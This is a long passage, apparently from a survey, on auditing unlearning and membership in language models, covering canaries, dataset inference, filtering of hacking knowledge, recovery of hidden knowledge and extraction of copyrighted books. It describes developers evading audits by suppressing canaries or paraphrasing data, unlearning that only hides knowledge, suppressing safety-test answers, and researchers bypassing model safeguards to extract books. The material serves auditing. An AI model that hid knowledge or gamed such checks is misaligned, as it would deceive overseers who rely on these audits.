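A model retrained without the articles would rank an average of about 0.2 canaries first by chance. The auditor therefore knows what result to expect from perfect deletion without retraining a model for comparison. If six canaries still rank first, that is strong evidence of incomplete deletion, because a retrained model would rank six or more first only about 7 times in 100 million. This probability holds even if the articles resemble one another, because the newspaper drew each canary separately.

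If no canary ranks first, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, compared with the original 75%. This bound assumes that canaries survive independently, but a fault in the unlearning run could easily spare a whole batch of articles.

The auditor should look at every canary's rank, not only at which canaries rank first. In a retrained model the ranks would average 500.5, with a standard error of about 20. An average of 440 would suggest many weak traces, none strong enough to put a canary first, while an average of 560 would suggest over-suppression.

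A model also forgets canaries when it keeps training on other text. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) reports that canaries became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 steps of their last appearance. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than strings the model had never seen. To test whether the unlearning procedure had any effect, the newspaper can leave some canaries out of its deletion request and check whether the model forgets those too.

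Researchers have already used planted data to show that deletions failed. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), fine-tuning left canaries exposed enough for an attacker to extract. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues planted poisoned examples, which are training data altered to damage a model or change its behaviour. Existing unlearning methods failed to remove the effects, although Pawelczyk and colleagues note that such methods had seemed effective against membership inference.

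If a partner site republishes an article with its hidden code, a correctly retrained model may still rank the canary first, so each copy needs its own string. The developer could also search the pages named in a deletion request for canaries, then suppress those strings and leave the articles alone, much as the GapWiden method of Tiwary and colleagues trains a model directly on the audit score. Crude suppression would push the canaries towards the bottom of their lists, where the newspaper would notice them, but a careful developer could avoid this.

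### How much planting does it take?

A low false positive rate doesn't help if the model never learns the canary. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted passages in 7,500 public-domain books and added the books to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the AUC of their best attack on machine-written passages. The attack divides the model's loss on a passage by another model's loss on the same passage.

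| Length of trap | Repeated 10 times | Repeated 100 times | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated very often worked at all well. Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. That is too much to add to a novel, but a website could hide the text in its code. Traps with the most surprising text were the easiest to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8.

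A publisher with many documents can insert the same random string into many of them. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested this on small models and then found a natural experiment in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's training data contains hashes, which are nearly random strings that turn up in posts about software. At a false positive rate of 5%, Wei and colleagues could reliably distinguish a real hash from random alternatives once it had appeared about 90 times. Some of the longest hashes needed far fewer appearances, in one case 12. In the tests on small models, strings were harder to detect when the training set included more other data, but easier to detect in larger models.

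The example with 200 canaries is therefore optimistic for pre-training if each string appears only once. If each had to appear 90 times, the newspaper would need 18,000 articles. It could use fewer canaries, but then finding none after deletion would be weaker evidence of forgetting. The method also doesn't help with articles from 2019 that a developer collected before the newspaper planted any canaries.

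Developers may also remove the canaries when they clean their data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes canaries whose copies differ slightly, so that deduplication misses them, but acknowledges that an informed developer could still target them. Filtering can't cause a false accusation, but it can make an article look absent or forgotten when only the canary was removed from the training data.

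### Can canaries speak for ordinary articles?

The choice of canary can greatly change the measured leakage. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed canaries that fine-tuned models memorize more readily. On a model with half a billion parameters, they detected 49.6% of these canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design. Neither figure estimates the detection rate for a news article.

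Strong canaries are the right choice for finding a flaw in a privacy mechanism. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that canaries closer to the private data may do more to reassure people that data like theirs is safe. That is closer to what the newspaper wants to know.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most careful study of how much the design matters. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion parameters on banking queries that included made-up customers, each with a four-digit code. They then ranked each customer's code among all 10,000 possibilities. A model that had not learned the codes would give a median rank of about 5,000. The table converts their results for codes that appeared eight times into approximate median ranks.

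| When the code appeared | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 780 | 23 |
| Middle fifth | 23 | 35 |
| Last fifth | 1 | 4,000 |

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. When it falls towards the end of training, late examples change the model very little, so the usual assumption that models remember recent data best can fail completely.

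A canary's rank also depends on the other canaries in the data. Codes that appeared four times had a median rank of about 970 when every canary appeared four times, but ranked first when the data also contained canaries that appeared more often. Context had the largest effect. When the training input already contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and the median rank was still worse than 4,300 after 64 appearances. When the input hid the code, it ranked first after 16 appearances. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to check that a conclusion still holds under such changes before extending it to other records.

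Canaries can be a misleading guide to prose in either direction. A model may retain a highly memorable string after it has forgotten a routine weather report. But in the PaLM 2 experiment described earlier, further training nearly erased the random strings and left the invented private facts easy to detect. An audit that planted only random strings might have passed that procedure. The newspaper should plant several kinds of text, including invented facts in ordinary sentences, and treat the result as evidence about the procedure more than about any particular article.

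### Pooling weak evidence over a whole collection

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes a test for works without canaries. An author gives a trusted arbiter the published work and comparable unpublished material, such as drafts. The arbiter, who can see the model's probabilities, combines several membership scores and tests whether the published texts, as a group, look more like training data than the unpublished ones.

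Pooling can turn a tiny effect into strong evidence. Suppose training raises the average score by 0.05 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.514 for single texts. With 100 texts in each group, the expected difference is only about a third of a standard error. With 10,000 in each group, it is 3.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large in about one in 5,000 tests. But pooling magnifies every other difference between the groups equally. If final versions score 0.05 standard deviations higher than drafts because they are better written, the test will falsely indicate training on the final versions even when the developer trained on neither.

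A publisher can fix the mismatch between drafts and final versions by choosing at random which version to release. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model write several paraphrases of each document. Each paraphrase carries a different watermark, a slight statistical increase in the use of certain words chosen with a secret key. The publisher releases one version and later tests whether a model assigns it a higher probability than it assigns the private ones.

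Rastogi and colleagues further trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four sets of test questions, with each question appearing once. Their method gave p-values between 0.0000066 and 0.0007, while ordinary membership attacks had AUCs of about 0.5. Dataset inference reached significance on only two of the four sets, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, and only when it could use other unseen questions for comparison.

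This is impressive for a single appearance, but the error rate relies on a standard t-test rather than the exact argument behind the rank test. In twelve checks on texts that the model had not trained on, the p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73. That is reassuring, but twelve checks can't confirm an error rate of one in 10,000. *VOW* (2026), which detects watermarks in text, used a million unmarked samples to check a nominal rate of one in 100,000, and found six false alarms against an expected ten. To use this method, a newspaper would also have to publish machine paraphrases of its own journalism.

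Zhang and colleagues object, using Harry Potter as an example, that publishing a work changes the rest of the training data. Randomly choosing which version to publish doesn't answer this objection. To calculate the actual false positive rate, one would have to imagine publishing each alternative version instead, letting the rest of the web change in response, and training a new model each time. STAMP has the same problem, because people read the wording it releases and may quote it.

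The objection matters even more for deletion. Suppose a developer retrains without the newspaper's articles but keeps other sites' quotations from them. The new model will probably still assign higher probability to the published versions than to the drafts, and dataset inference will wrongly indicate that a perfect deletion failed. It is better to compare the deleted articles with published articles that the developer held out at random before training, because other sites could have quoted both groups.

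### Guarantees from the training process

Developers can also organize training so that a claim about deletion follows from how they built the model rather than from a later search for traces of the data.

| Process | What it certifies | Main cost | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on shards | The deleted text had no influence, apart from copies elsewhere | Many separate models, each trained on less data | A canary experiment on a language model |
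| Differential privacy | No single record had much influence | Added noise, which lowers quality | Fine-tuning and some pre-training |
| Certified removal | The updated model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one | Restrictions on training, and sometimes full retraining | Experiments on Shakespeare's text |
| Training records | Which texts the developer used, if the records are complete | Disclosure and storage | BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo |

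If the developer used the disputed articles only in fine-tuning, it can repeat that stage without them. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, did this with two models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out 200 records each time. They note that a developer who can do this for a given request can release the retrained model. Repeating fine-tuning does not reveal whether the same articles were also in the pre-training data.

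Gulati and Wunder mainly used retraining to test the audit. A correctly retrained model had an AUC of 0.257 against one benchmark's supposed non-members, and 0.523 against unused records from the same pool as the deleted ones. They judged approximate methods against a valid comparison on only one combination of model and data, and none of the three methods passed their combined test of forgetting, selectivity and preserved performance.

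Sharding, described in the first section, trains a separate model on each portion of the data. With 20 shards, deleting one article means repeating about 5% of the training. But 100 articles scattered at random would almost certainly affect 19 or 20 of the shards, so sharding would save little or no retraining unless the developer keeps each publisher's work together. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* gives sharding a canary exposure of zero by design, but judges it unsuited to the deletion scenario the paper tested.

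Differential privacy limits the influence of every record from the start, so it offers some protection even to people who never ask for deletion. Developers have used it to fine-tune language models, including Gemma 2 in *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024). In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it had pre-trained with differential privacy.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε and on what counts as a record. An ε of 4 still allows an attack to detect up to about 55% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If each passage is protected with an ε of 2, the guarantee for a thousand passages from the same newspaper can be as weak as an ε of 2,000, which is effectively no guarantee. Panda and colleagues used canaries to test a model with a theoretical ε of 4. They found a lower bound on ε of about 1, which is consistent with the theoretical value, whereas a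 lower bound above 4 would have refuted it.

Certified removal applies the (ε, δ) definition from the first section to an update of an existing model. The developer may still have to retrain when approximation errors build up, and *Hard to Forget* criticizes existing definitions for setting no practical limit on the computation this takes. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited certified methods on image data and Shakespeare's text, a very different setting from a commercial model.

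Training records are the easiest of these for an outsider to understand. Most of BLOOM's training data is public, and Wei and colleagues used a search tool to count how often each hash appeared in it. A newspaper could search for its own articles the same way. If the model has since undergone unlearning, the newspaper would learn only what the developer originally trained it on, and would still need evidence about what the unlearning removed.

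## Auditing the removal of dangerous knowledge

A newspaper wants to know what happened to particular articles, but a developer who says that a model no longer knows how to break into computer systems is making a claim about what people can do with the model. Documents on hacking matter only because they are one way the model could have learned how to do it, so a safety auditor has to test the capability itself.

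### Forgetting documents and losing knowledge

Suppose a developer deletes 500 reports on a software flaw and retrains the model from scratch without them. The model has forgotten the reports perfectly, but it may still be able to explain the flaw, because a textbook and the software maker's repair notes describe it too. Even exact unlearning doesn't remove facts that the retain set also contains.

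A model may also be able to infer a fact that no remaining text states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts from encyclopedias. They found that related facts left in a model can be used to infer a deleted fact that seems to be gone, and that even related facts the model holds with low confidence can seriously undermine the unlearning.

Conversely, a membership attack can detect a text whose content the model can't use. The texts that LiRA detected most confidently were ones the model would in practice never recite. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports a similar pattern after unlearning. With one method, the model's answers on three topics had almost no wording in common with the reference answers, yet the membership attack scored at least 0.998 on all three. The overlap in wording was only 0.06 to 0.11 before unlearning, so it had little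 room to fall. But the membership score rose from between 0.92 and 0.99, so it plainly wasn't tracking what the model could still say.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by removing dangerous material before training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights released in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training texts and from the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*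 that the previous model had scored 33%.

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. General programming skill probably explains much of what remained, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing a correct one. The filter may also have missed some material. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

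A membership test on the removed documents could help explain the remaining ability. If they still scored like training data, the most likely explanation would be that copies had slipped through the filter. If the test could detect similar documents that Moonshot had kept, but not the removed ones, the filter probably worked on the removed documents and the remaining ability came from elsewhere. Neither result would change the 81%. The test also couldn't cover the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model learns largely from its own attempts and there may be no document to test. Anyone can download the weights, but an outsider would need Moonshot's list of what it removed to run the test.

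Government institutes in Britain and the United States directly tested what an earlier model, Kimi K3, could do. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and 28.5 for the leading US models. The steps vary in difficulty, so the comparison is rough. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block such work. Running the same tests on K3.1 Pro with and without the filtering would measure the filter's effect far better than any test on documents.

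### Asking for forgotten facts in other ways

Unlearning is harder to audit than filtering, because the model did learn the material and may only have stopped showing it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a collaboration between Microsoft Research and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They announced the study in a Microsoft Research post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on November 30, 2026.

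The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on all 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then applied four unlearning methods to remove two of the authors, about whom TOFU has 40 questions. A second language model turned each question into eight kinds of prompt, for instance by rewording it, setting up a role or claiming authority, and revised any prompt that failed. A third model, the judge, scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

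| Unlearning method | Forget quality | PrivLeak | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 29.43 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.28 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.41 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.93 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality, and its PrivLeak score, which comes from a membership attack, was in MUSE's passing range. Yet the prompts appeared to recover about three quarters of the answers. The recovery rate also depended heavily on the form of the question. With RMU, it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to complete a passage and 70% when the prompt offered multiple-choice answers.

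These recovery rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. In the paper's main example, the model recovers Kuwait City as the birthplace of an invented author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had never read about him could guess that from his name. When a person checked ten of the judge's decisions, seven were right. In two of the three errors, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a recovery. Revising failed prompts also gives the model several chances to pass a low threshold with a lucky guess.

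Comparing these rates with the 87.5% before unlearning can't distinguish memories from guesses. The same prompts should also be run on a model trained without the data about the two authors. If that model "recovered" 20% of the answers, the study would be strong evidence that unlearning failed, but if it recovered 70%, the unlearning would look fairly successful. This control takes little extra work, because computing TOFU's forget quality already requires such a model.

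Gupta and colleagues also asked the questions in seven other languages and counted only 33 leaks in 1,116 tests. They measured these leaks by how much wording the answers shared with a reference answer, so the result isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

### Brief retraining and hidden states

People who can download a model's weights can also train it further. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (not the 2025 paper with the same main title), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the material the models were supposed to have forgotten. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the original MUSE news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

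| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Even SAM, which is designed to resist this kind of retraining, and PARS, the researchers' own method, didn't prevent a substantial recovery. However, two of the retrained models recited the articles better than the original model had before any unlearning. Some of their performance must come from new learning, since the retraining used part of the forget set and the test covered all of it.

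A cleaner design is to retrain a model on some of the deleted facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024, and accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. Because the retraining didn't include the tested facts, the recovery is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

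Unlearning can hide knowledge in this way because a model's output reveals only part of its internal state. At each position, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts this into a score for every possible next token. Only the differences between these scores affect the next-token probabilities, so a change in the hidden state that adds 5 to every score leaves the output the same. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that information can therefore remain in the hidden state while the output reveals none of it.

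The proof shows only that this can happen, so a small decoder was trained on the hidden states at each layer to test whether it does. The training used 80% of the forget set's questions, and the rest were kept for testing. On invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, the decoder generally recovered more of the deleted material than the models' own answers revealed. For example, an unlearned model gave 2004 as the year of a party described in a news article, while the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005. An auditor should also train the same kind of decoder on a model that never saw the material, because a decoder can learn to guess answers from its training questions.

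In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) find the same problem with knowledge of hacking. They examined public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, and conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter from A to D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, as 新智元 reports.

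In a few of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. This is convincing evidence that those models still held the facts, because they can hardly have learned them from such a small change.

Other evidence suggests that unlearning sometimes does more than hide knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a measure of whether a model recognizes a fact even when it conceals the answer. When researchers trained a model to hide what it knew, the measure stayed at 0.85, compared with about 0.30 for facts the model didn't know. After unlearning with RMU, it fell from 0.85 to 0.39 on one model, close to the 0.35 for unknown facts. Removing the knowledge could produce this drop, but so could moving it somewhere the measure can't detect. On Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters,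 RMU lowered recognition of biology facts from 0.91 to 0.46, yet Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoder recovered substantial hazardous biology knowledge from a Zephyr model unlearned with the same method. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a single internal measure as proof that the knowledge is gone.

### Has a safety test leaked into training?

Safety researchers also use membership inference to check whether a test's questions were in a model's training data. Training on the answers to a hacking test may make a model look more dangerous than it is, while training on the answers to an honesty test may make it look safer. A developer could also run unlearning on the test questions, which would lower the score without removing much of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

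A test that finds no leak is usually weak evidence. Mou, who worked on the FUMA benchmark described earlier, notes that membership attacks generally fail when a model has made a single pass through trillions of tokens. Suppose a leak would raise the average membership score by 0.05 standard deviations, and an auditor compares all 1,987 WMDP-cyber questions with an equal number of matched new ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor would miss the leak about 53% of the time, so a negative result would lower the odds of a leak by only about 44% (0.53/0.95 ≈ 0.56). A leak could also consist of paraphrased questions or a discussion of the answers, which could teach the model what it needed without the original wording appearing in its training data.

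Membership inference is more likely to work if the developer ran unlearning on the test questions, because unlearning usually involves many passes over a small set of texts. Mou considers these conditions ideal for membership inference. The auditor should also check the questions for over-suppression.

Test designers can prepare for this problem before they release a test. They can plant random strings in its files, or use the watermarked rewording that made test questions detectable after a single appearance in training. They can also keep some questions private. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 55% on private ones of the same difficulty, the public score is inflated, whether or not a membership test finds anything. If a model that has undergone unlearning scores much higher on the private questions, that would suggest the developer suppressed its answers to the public test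 but left the knowledge in the model.

### Choosing measurements that fit the claim

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer filtered out certain documents | Training records, canaries or a membership test | Similar documents that the filter kept |
| The model doesn't reveal the knowledge when asked | Varied prompts, with many answers to each | A model never trained on the material |
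| The weights don't contain the knowledge | Retraining on some facts and testing others, and reading hidden states | The same tests on a model never trained on the material |
| The model gives little help with an attack | Realistic tasks, with the tools an attacker would have | The model before removal, and other available models |

The auditor needs many answers to each prompt because a model may refuse or fail once and succeed later. In the TOFU experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model unlearned with PARS had a leakage score of 13.0 on single answers but 73.7 over 64 sampled answers. Its membership score fell from −1.8 before unlearning to −104.6, by far the lowest of any model, so an audit based on that score would have reported that the unlearning was very successful. Some of the leakage over 64 answers was probably luck, because a model unlearned with RMU scored 96.7, higher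 than the original model's 84.3. As in the Microsoft study, the never-trained model's score indicates how much leakage to attribute to luck.

A low test score can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress internal features linked to hacking. Accuracy on WMDP-cyber fell to 26.8%, close to guessing. But when the researchers asked for written answers to 100 of the prompts, 91% of the responses were empty. Random interference produced almost as many empty responses. An auditor should therefore read the model's written answers as well as count its correct choices.

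The tests must also match the access an attacker will have. A developer may suppress knowledge without changing the weights, by adding a hidden instruction or a rule for choosing words. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can remove these additions. They may still be useful for a model that customers reach only through the developer's interface, but they offer no protection once the weights are public.

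*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no standard procedure settles whether a model has lost the knowledge or only hides it. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects as evidence one family of recovery methods, which optimizes the model's input directly. A powerful enough search can supply the answer itself, even if the model doesn't contain it, which is another reason to repeat every recovery test on a model that never had the knowledge.

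Membership tests are most useful for checking that a data filter ran as intended. Before filtering, the developer can give an outside auditor a sample of documents that the filter should remove and another sample that it should keep. The auditor plants random strings in both, repeating each one often enough for a model to learn it. The auditor then has the trained model rank each planted string in a list of similar strings that weren't planted. If the strings from the kept documents rank near the top and those from the removed documents rank no better than chance, the filter worked on the samples. For the test to be fair, the planted strings must look alike in both groups, and the developer must not know which documents contain them.

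## Using membership results in copyright and data protection disputes

A legal dispute over the newspaper's articles can depend on whether the developer used them, whether the model contains them, or whether the developer has removed them. A membership score is relevant to each question, but there is usually better evidence.

| Question | What a membership result adds | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
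| Did the developer use the work? | A reason to investigate, because an outsider can't establish the error rate for one article | Disclosed training data, download logs, internal messages, planted strings |
| Does the model contain the work? | Very little, because scores didn't track extraction in the largest experiment | Long passages that the model reproduces |
| Has the developer removed the work? | A positive result can refute the claim, but a null result is weak support | Records of retraining, comparison with a retrained model, determined attempts at extraction |

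Whether a model contains part of a work is a separate question from whether the developer obtained that work. For example, a model may contain a passage from a book the developer never obtained, because websites quoted the passage.

A developer who expects a lawsuit can also weaken a membership test in advance. Ertan and colleagues had language models paraphrase texts, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the paraphrases. Membership attacks using the original texts did much worse on this model than on one fine-tuned on the originals. A null result therefore can't clear a developer of using a work, and only records would reveal the paraphrasing. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal said in an October 2026 talk that positive results can provide evidence that a model trained on a book, but not definitive proof.

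### Why long verbatim output is strong evidence

Any good language model can complete a short phrase that was not in its training data. A long passage is much harder to reproduce because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. If a model gives each token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of about 30%, the chance of producing 50 tokens in a row is 0.3^50, or about 7 in 10^27. At 90% per token, the chance is about 0.5%.

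Researchers can calculate this probability without waiting for the model to produce the passage. The method, called probabilistic extraction, works like this:

1. Take 100 tokens of the text, and use the first 50 as the prompt and the last 50 as the target.
2. Run the model once over all 100 tokens, which gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. At each position in the target, keep only the 40 most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. This matches a common way of generating text, in which the model samples only from those 40.
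4. Multiply the probabilities of the 50 target tokens.

If a model has probability p of producing the exact target in one attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced a definition of extraction based on this chance. The older test checks only whether the model's most likely continuation matches the target, so it can miss a passage that the model would produce one time in five.

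Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token. To check that ordinary prediction couldn't reach this threshold, they tested Llama 3.1 models on four books published after training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close. In one of the books, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 10^−16, roughly 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

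Famous quotations in a book can make it look as though a model was trained on that book. The researchers also tested Phi 4, a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced text in four small areas of the book, including quoted passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had almost certainly memorized these from other sources. Extraction therefore shows that a passage was in the training data, but the accuser still has to show where the developer got it.

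How a researcher prompts a model can also produce false evidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, repeated a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. It worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. But it also made Llama 2, a model from 2023, output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, so its success with the Gretzky line was not evidence of memorization.

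The same paper measured how much length matters. The researchers prompted the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with 50-token excerpts from Wikipedia passages in its training data and from comparable passages written after its cutoff.

| Length of target | Reproduced, in training data | Reproduced, not in training data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

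Ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction of short targets. For long targets, the only match among the supposedly unseen passages was in fact text the model had trained on. The difference in date between the training passages and the supposedly unseen ones is unlikely to explain why a model reproduces 50 tokens exactly, although earlier sections criticized comparisons between groups that differ in date.

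### What the 200-book study found

Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated p for each passage, and measured how much of the book lay in targets whose p exceeded a given threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the developer of Llama. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

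| Model | Book | Covered at p ≥ 1% | Covered at p ≥ 10% | Covered at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
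| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models memorized almost nothing of most books, so failed extraction is very weak evidence that a developer never used a book. A low average can also hide books that a model memorized almost entirely. Llama 3.1 could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized nearly all of Harry Potter and *1984*. Given the opening words of Harry Potter, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel, though the researchers had to supply chapter headings where it would otherwise have stopped.

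The result also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, 50-token prompts gave coverage of about 12.5%, while 800-token prompts gave nearly 80%. An expert who used only short prompts could seriously understate what the model contains.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization, because memorization varies so much from book to book, even for the same author. That seems right about what a model contains, but whether the developer downloaded and trained on Books3 is much the same question for every author in the collection.

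Commercial services rarely give outsiders the probabilities that this method needs. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, instead asked four commercial models from 2025 to continue the opening of a book, then kept asking for more. They counted only closely matching passages of at least 100 words. In the best run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The experiments covered 13 books, and most recovered 10% or less of the book.

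### Output that differs by a comma

Tests for exact wording miss copies with trivial changes. A continuation fails the test if a single punctuation mark differs, although a judge comparing the two texts would hardly notice. Counting every near-copy is difficult because there are more than a trillion ways to change one or two tokens in a 50-token passage.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, describe a method for estimating the probability that a model will reproduce a text nearly verbatim. The method keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are within five token edits of the original. This total can be lower than the true probability but never higher. The method takes about as much computation as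 generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from random sampling can need about 100,000.

The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that they extracted from the largest OLMo 2 model.

| Test | Exact wording | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| The single most likely continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The probability of a match is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most common test (top left cell) found less than a quarter as many passages as the broadest test. The rates for passages the model hadn't trained on stayed close to zero.

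The near-verbatim test found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* in the largest Llama 2 model that the exact test had missed. For 1,289 of them, the probability of the exact wording was zero. This can happen because one token outside the model's top 40 rules out the exact text, even if the model would reproduce all the rest. In one case, the only difference was a space after a dash.

Any deletion test that looks only for exact wording has a serious weakness. An unlearning procedure could reduce the measured probability to zero by pushing a single token of each passage out of the top 40, while the model still produced the article with one word changed.

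### Text that is in the model but out of reach

A model can also assign a passage a probability that is suspiciously high but still far too low for anyone to obtain the passage from it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared four books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the later books, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a Hunger Games prequel. They then set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability of any remaining passage, which gave thresholds from 10^−27 to 10^−21.

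By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that someone could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% allowing for small edits. To have a 95% chance of obtaining a passage with a probability of 10^−21, someone would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts.

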